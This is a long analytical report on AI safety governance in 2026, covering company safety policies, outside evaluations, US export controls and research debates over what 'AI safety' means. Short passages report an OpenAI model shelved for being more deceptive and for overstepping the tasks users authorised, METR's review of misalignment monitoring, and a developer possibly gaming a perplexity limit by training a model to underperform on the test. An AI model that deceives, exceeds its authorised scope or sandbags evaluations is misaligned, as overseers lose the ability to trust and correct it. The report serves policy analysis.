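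Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff first describe the abilities that serve as thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Staff then test the model and choose safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous answers and controls against theft of the model. They describe the remaining risk in a Risk Report, and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company may go ahead. After deciding, they normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic.

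An AI developer both writes the safety standard and judges whether its own model meets it, whereas a food company that judges its own ingredient to be "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) must at least apply a standard set by law.

The tests often fail to give a clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers exam questions may be little help in a laboratory. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. In doubtful cases the company added the safeguards anyway.

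The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model could open new routes to severe harm, its capability is "Critical" and it needs safeguards even during development.

| Question | Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 |
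|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | The most severe, such as threats to human existence | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Which abilities does the company look for? | Help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
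| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| What if a rival takes less care? | The company may take the rival's risks into account, with the approval of its board and trust | The company may relax its requirements if it says so publicly and overall risk does not meaningfully rise |

Both companies have much larger disasters in mind than those covered by the state laws, whose threshold is just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic's policy explicitly uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not California's, and the company deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. California can enforce that framework, so a company has a reason to keep its more ambitious promises out of it. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complained in October 2026 that Anthropic's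 compliance framework was weaker than its main policy and had no binding rules on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

Companies also change which risks they track. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, covered persuasion, but the 2025 version left persuasion to the company's other rules. Three months later, the European Commission's Code of Practice made "harmful manipulation" one of the four risks that signatories must assess.

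Anthropic keeps a public log of revisions to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. It reworded its thresholds for automated AI research in April 2026 and for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. Some of these changes made vague wording clearer, and outsiders can use the log to compare versions, but only the company's board has to approve the changes.

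### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

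Anthropic explained that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one did not produce the clear evidence it had hoped to show governments and competitors. American politics had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had found that nobody could yet protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

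The company's main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promised to delay if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures that Anthropic had not yet matched. Neither promise covered a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worried the company most. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Any company has that freedom, and the old promise was valuable because it limited Anthropic's.

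Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises could be trusted. The critics had a good point about timing, because Anthropic already had competitors when it promised in 2023 to pause if necessary, and such a promise matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic had a better case on the consequences, because a pause by one of several similar developers might do little to reduce the total risk.

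The new policy also lets Anthropic justify a risk partly by comparing its models with the alternatives, although it requires the company to report the absolute risk. The old policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could teach an amateur to make a nerve agent. Each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would change little, because the amateur would use another. All five could then keep selling their models, even though together they had created a serious danger.

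On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web, and the statement's organisers cited the decision to drop the unilateral commitments. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Someone could sign and still believe that Anthropic was the most careful of the leading developers. Mowshowitz had written in October that a company could be the best available and still not be good enough.

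A harsher criticism of AI companies is "safetywashing", a term modelled on "greenwashing" that means using the language of safety to win trust while sacrificing little for it. Calvin's complaints, including the loss of the pause and heavy spending on automating AI research, give the charge some support. Amodei replied in October with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, such as supporting SB 53, filtering biological questions strictly and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He argued that a responsible company at the frontier could raise standards for the whole industry. His list is good evidence against pure pretence, though a company can make real sacrifices and still impose more risk than the public would accept.

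### What outside evaluators could see

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February 2026 claim that the danger from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had judged what the models could do mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

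In October, three METR researchers assessed the August report's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one and less because of the company's safeguards and training. The first reason will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

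Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could not inspect the company's systems or question its evidence as an auditor might. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

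Anthropic itself had become less confident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks.

METR received much more information for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set its threshold for automated AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress. In its public report, the company wrote that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026),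 the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, but it can have large consequences when a company's duties begin at 2. The February policy required outside review only if a model had reached the doubling threshold and the company had redacted important parts of its report, so a company that placed its model just below the threshold could avoid a compulsory review. Anthropic invited METR to do a review anyway. It had also given its trust the power to request one, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power by August.

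The public still could not check METR's reasoning, because it saw only some of the grounds for METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone who worries about a race.

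In September Amodei had promised evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has a small staff, some of whom have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR's blunt reviews show that it can criticise a company it depends on. But it can do little more than publish what Anthropic lets it publish, while a bank supervisor has legal authority to stay and can have the bank punished.

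### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can still hold back a model that fails its own standards. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who led safety work at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

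No regulator had ordered this, and OpenAI gave up a planned release despite fierce competition. It also had business reasons to wait. Customers do not want software that deceives them, and Florida was already suing the company over its safety claims. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was fairly short. The episode is still evidence that a company's own standards can hold back a release. It is weaker evidence that they would do so if the delay were a year instead of a few weeks, because the same managers would decide whether to keep the standard.

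### The government's unpublished criteria

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to a timeline by the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have required licences without statutory authority, and that the order cited none.

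Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, calls the ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5, "chaotic". A company that cannot tell which users are foreign may have to block everyone to comply with such a ban. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July.

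In late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. By October, a Lawfare article had called the result a de facto licensing system. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

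EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that the export controls did not cover other models with similar hacking abilities. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the department's letter to Anthropic "standardless" and noted that the company was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Officials may instead have had good evidence that Anthropic's models were unusually dangerous, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without published criteria.

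Suppose an inspector closes a town's climbing frame without saying which injuries count or how many are too many. The maker can dispute the number of broken wrists, but it cannot show that the frame meets the standard, and it does not know what to change. If it points out that she left a similar frame open, she can reply, without explaining, that the two differ. Parents who think she should also count concussions do not know whether she already does.

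AI companies face a similar difficulty and have fewer legal remedies than most regulated firms. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually invite public comment on a new rule and explain its reasons in court if someone sues. The 2018 statute behind the Commerce Department's export controls exempts decisions made under it from most of these requirements. A company could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. But a lawsuit takes months, and a company that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to settle privately. A formally voluntary request is even harder to challenge, because the government can answer that the company agreed to it.

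Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models to pass published test questions, and attackers could use details of a dangerous ability. Officials could keep those secret and still publish the list of harms, the threshold for each and the procedure for an appeal. China's standard for generative AI services sets out the risks it covers and the pass marks without printing every question. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky, but he also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

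### Disputes over definitions and measurement

Companies have also proposed what the government's standard should be. On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that under this proposal the centre could not block a model, and a company could release one if the centre missed its deadline.

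Khan objects that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or the ability of AI to improve itself. OpenAI wanted the centre to develop such methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. Those companies have the models and much of the expertise. Khan argues that the government could acquire both, and that an agency which keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever is best informed.

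The blueprint also limits safety to catastrophic risks, leaving out privacy, discrimination, fraud and harm to consumers. Khan considers this its most consequential choice. Khan thinks it is defensible, because catastrophes are the worst outcome, and also convenient for developers, because it shifts much of the burden to government. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

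On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they proposed using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Testers record the probability it gave to the word that came. If it gave each correct word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. When the probabilities differ, testers use their geometric mean. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next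 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the geometric mean of 1/2 and 1/8 is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4.

The measure is inexpensive, precise and applicable to any language model. It also avoids arguments over whether a model has "approached" a vaguely worded threshold. But it measures general ability, as the computing thresholds in Biden's order and SB 53 do indirectly, and doesn't measure how people will use the model.

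Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer near the limit could train its model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other abilities intact. He also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or attacking a network without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity might therefore change how companies build models without making those models less powerful.

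## What researchers think AI safety should mean, and what has been measured

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure a model's power, but both say they want to prevent catastrophes. Researchers have been arguing about the more basic question of which harms "AI safety" should cover. Some want it to cover every harm that AI causes, while others want to keep catastrophes separate. Several studies have measured how separate the people who work on catastrophes are from those who work on present-day harms, and whether attention to one kind of harm reduces concern about the other.

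### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of the meanings of words about harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. The word later came to include milder behaviour, such as a single or unintended act, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online, which he calls horizontal creep.

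Fearnley and Habli argue that AI has stretched the meaning of "safety" both horizontally and vertically. They start from the engineers' definition, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They chose it because international standards use it, many researchers see AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, and its meaning is fairly clear. In their account, the term has stretched horizontally to include human extinction and systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and vertically to include milder psychological effects, such as anxiety and isolation.

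On this account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alondra Nelson were both defending broader meanings of the word "safety" when they argued in 2024 over what it should cover. The fifteen-year-old's eating disorder is a less clear case of creep, because the engineers' definition already included serious injury to health. A chatbot that only left her feeling lonelier would be a better example.

How much the meaning of "safety" has widened depends on the starting point. Extinction is a late addition if AI safety began with engineering, but an original concern if it began with Norbert Wiener's fear of machines that dominate people. Fearnley and Habli rely on quotations from official papers, research and campaign groups. They did not count how often people used "safe" in each sense over time, so they show that the wide meanings exist but not when or how quickly they spread.

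Fearnley and Habli decline to call the wider definition of safety good or bad because it has both kinds of effect. It brings neglected harms into risk assessments and forces anyone writing a safety case to say which harms the case covers. But it also causes quarrels within the field and can make the word "safety" useless. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli ask researchers and policymakers to state which meaning they are using. This would prevent some confusion, but legislators would still have to choose a meaning.

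### The case for covering every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose a definition through conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask which meaning of a word would serve people best rather than what it means now. They want a concept of AI safety that explains what the field's typical projects have in common and helps to reduce harm. They conclude that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI.

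They expect many safety researchers to agree with this definition if asked, but think the field often behaves as though it were false. They cite the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, whose main stated reason for existing is that powerful AI might pose the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Another example is an influential 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that defines the field with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". These examples show a tendency, but a selection of mission statements cannot show how common it is.

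The argument from shared subject matter is strong because most technical safety research uses existing models and its methods work for many kinds of harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained them. A definition limited to future catastrophes would exclude much of this work, and one limited to engineering methods would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition also leaves out, for example, some research on who should hold power over AI and on justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

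The argument about reducing harm compares three imaginary research communities. One ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering projects. According to the argument, the first community should do best because it can choose any project, including work on catastrophes if that turns out to be the most valuable.

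This conclusion follows easily if the community can judge how much harm each project will prevent, but often it can't. Suppose a fund can afford one of two projects. One would save 500 people from wrongly losing their benefits and show results within a year. The other would lower the chance of an attack killing a million people by somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand, so its expected benefit is between one and 1,000 lives saved. A committee that has to show results will tend to choose the first project every year, which is a reasonable argument for setting money aside for preventing catastrophes, under a separate name.

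Separate names also help assign responsibility. Someone who tests whether a model can help make nerve agents needs different training from someone who tests hiring software for bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object to a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. They want companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and both kinds of research to appear at the same conferences. This is sensible advice for researchers, who can belong to several fields at once, but it is less useful for drafting a statute, because an inspector cannot test a model for every possible harm.

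### What the research covers, and for whom

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also favour a broad meaning and support it with a review of published research. They searched two large indexes for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images that a program misclassifies. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included a few papers on superintelligence.

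They conclude that tying AI safety to existential risk gives a false picture of the field. It may also drive away researchers who don't share that concern, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

The review shows that much published work on safe AI is ordinary engineering, but its method made that result more likely. A search for "robust" finds many papers on noisy data, although the review excluded papers with no stated safety motive. It left out online forums and most preprints, where much work on loss of control appears. The search ended on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, so it provides little evidence about the period in which governments adopted the term.

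*Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, reports on a January 2023 workshop where engineers, AI researchers and lawyers tried to work out why safety is harder to define for AI than for aircraft. An AI system might count as safe if it harms nobody, if it does more good than harm, or if it does less harm than whatever it replaces. Regulators have used versions of all three. The food-additive standard nearly requires harmlessness, the drug standard weighs good against harm, and the EU's Code of Practice lets developers compare a new model with an older one.

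In their 2023 *Science* article "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar warned that unchecked digital technologies serve the pursuit of power and profit at the expense of human rights. If they are right, it is not enough for technical experts to list the harms, because the people who control a system may be part of the danger.

Wang gives an example of how the term can hide a disagreement. Officials who fear Chinese competition and researchers who fear extinction can both support limits on advanced chip exports to China in the name of AI safety. But rivalry with China could itself make a catastrophe more likely, and that trade-off is easy to overlook when both groups use the same word. Wang's idea of safety as a boundary object explains how such an alliance can hold together. It doesn't show that the word created the alliance, since the United States had military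 and commercial reasons to restrict the chips anyway.

### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They selected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and labelled them by keywords such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics. Among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, they found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

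Part of that result comes from the method. Each paper affects the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to receive the same label. An author who has written only safety papers cannot, by definition, have co-written a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record, which suggests a less divided field than the headline figure does.

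Roytburg and Miller also warn that links between safety and ethics research depend on very few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appeared on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the division between the fields. They found that 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. Only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers could do so, so by this measure ethics researchers were as well connected to safety researchers as to one another.

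*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measured how much AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other's field. It covered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, many of them from company laboratories. A language model scored nearly all of the papers from 1 to 4 on how seriously they engaged with the other field and on how far they combined the two fields' ideas. About 95 per cent scored below 3 on both. Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to the other field.

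Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the largest group "disengaged" and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a low score cannot show that the omission was deliberate. Someone who writes about noisy images has little reason to mention racial bias. The scoring was also uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their scores agreed moderately at best with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figure is not independent.

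The 163 papers that dealt with both fields had much in common, and about three-quarters from each side discussed whether safety claims rest on good evidence. This matters in practice to regulators, who rely on the same tests whether they want to prevent discrimination or cyberattacks.

Both studies support the conclusion that if a government consults only one group, it will probably hear little about the other's subject. Neither examined who advised legislators, so neither can show that the divide produced narrower laws. Even being consulted may not be enough, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy found when it took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice.

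### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics of the catastrophic definition believe that it distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this argument into steps and questions each one. Some critics say, for example, that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, that would not show that anyone was neglecting present harms.

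Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public. In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Other participants read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential threats differed from those of the control group.

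| | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI could cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | Up 0.28 | Not reported | Up 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Not reported | Up 0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Not reported | Up 0.36, not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |
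| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not reported | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, not significant |

The significance levels are adjusted for the large number of tests. Only the 0.42 fall in May gives the distraction argument any support, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

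This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and weaker still about governments, because a participant can give every risk a high score while a committee with time for one hearing has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, also notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Some institutional evidence also counts against a simple distraction effect. For example, Biden's executive order was broad, although its reporting duties were narrow.

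Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, found that public concern rises when messages stress nearby harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Politicians may therefore win more support for safety laws by talking about harms to teenagers than by talking about superintelligence, even if the laws mainly concern biological weapons.

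These studies asked people which risks worried them, not what they think "AI safety" means. A survey could describe cases such as a man jailed because of faulty facial recognition, a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a model that helps design a virus, and ask which ones an "AI safety agency" should handle. Half the participants could see the name "AI security agency" instead. The results would show whether the British government's change of name altered what the public expected of its institute, but not what the institute ought to do.

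### AI safety and Gallie's conditions

The history of AI policy allows a fuller test of whether safety is an essentially contested concept.

| Gallie's condition | Evidence from AI | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisive | Companies advertise their products as safe, and states sue them if the claim is false. J. D. Vance spoke of safety with scorn, but still wanted "reliable" power plants | Yes |
| Internally complex | Legislators have had to make separate decisions about deaths, property damage, causes and benefits | Yes |
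| Variously describable | In 2025 California put mass casualties first in one law and suicidal chatbot users first in another | Yes |
| Open | Chatbots that form relationships with children created a safety problem that few legislators had foreseen | Yes |
| Used against rivals | Yudkowsky and Nelson each knew and attacked the other's definition, but most research papers ignore the other field | Yes in policy, less so in research |
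| Common exemplar | Accident researchers, content moderators and product engineers learned from different traditions | Doubtful |
| Fruitful competition | Critics got discrimination back into the EU's Code as a risk to consider, while Britain's institute simply dropped bias | Sometimes |

The lack of a common exemplar is the most serious problem, because Gallie used that condition to distinguish a real contest over a concept from a muddle. Aviation and medicine might serve as exemplars, since policy proposals for AI already echo both. But they are examples of safety in general, and each side can pick the part it likes, such as independent inspectors or the weighing of benefits against risks.

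"Safe", as a description of an AI system, is best seen as essentially contested, while "AI safety", as the name of a field, is partly just ambiguous. Separate names for preventing extinction and preventing bias would settle much of the argument about which papers belong at which conference, but people would still disagree about how many injured teenagers a society should accept in return for a useful chatbot.

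### Do definitions cause regulation or follow it?

A sceptic could accept this verdict and still think it hardly matters. They could argue that disasters and powerful interests produce regulation, and that lawyers find a definition to fit. Much of the history supports this view. The elixir deaths, thalidomide, the lawsuits over dead teenagers and the Grok scandal all came shortly before new laws. Trump ended the reporting duties for large models because he had won an election, not because anyone had found a better definition of safety.

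But the wording of a law has sometimes prevailed over interests. The Delaney clause stopped the FDA from approving two dyes with trivial risks, although it didn't keep saccharin off the market when the public wanted it. These cases suggest that a definition can bind officials and companies until enough voters, or a powerful enough group, want to change it.

The timing of drafts can also help separate the two explanations. The head of the FDA began pressing for a stronger drug law four years before the elixir deaths. The disaster helps explain why Congress acted in 1938, but the law's contents may be partly due to that earlier work. Researchers could check whether the definitions in AI laws also predate the events that made the laws popular.

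A stronger test would look for a definition that changed while a company's interests stayed much the same, as happened with OpenAI. It dropped persuasion from its own safety framework a few months before it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires the company to assess manipulation but lets it decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk. If OpenAI's assessments for European officials now examine manipulation in detail and barely mention discrimination, the Code's definition has probably changed what the company does. If they give both the same few paragraphs, the sceptic's explanation is better.
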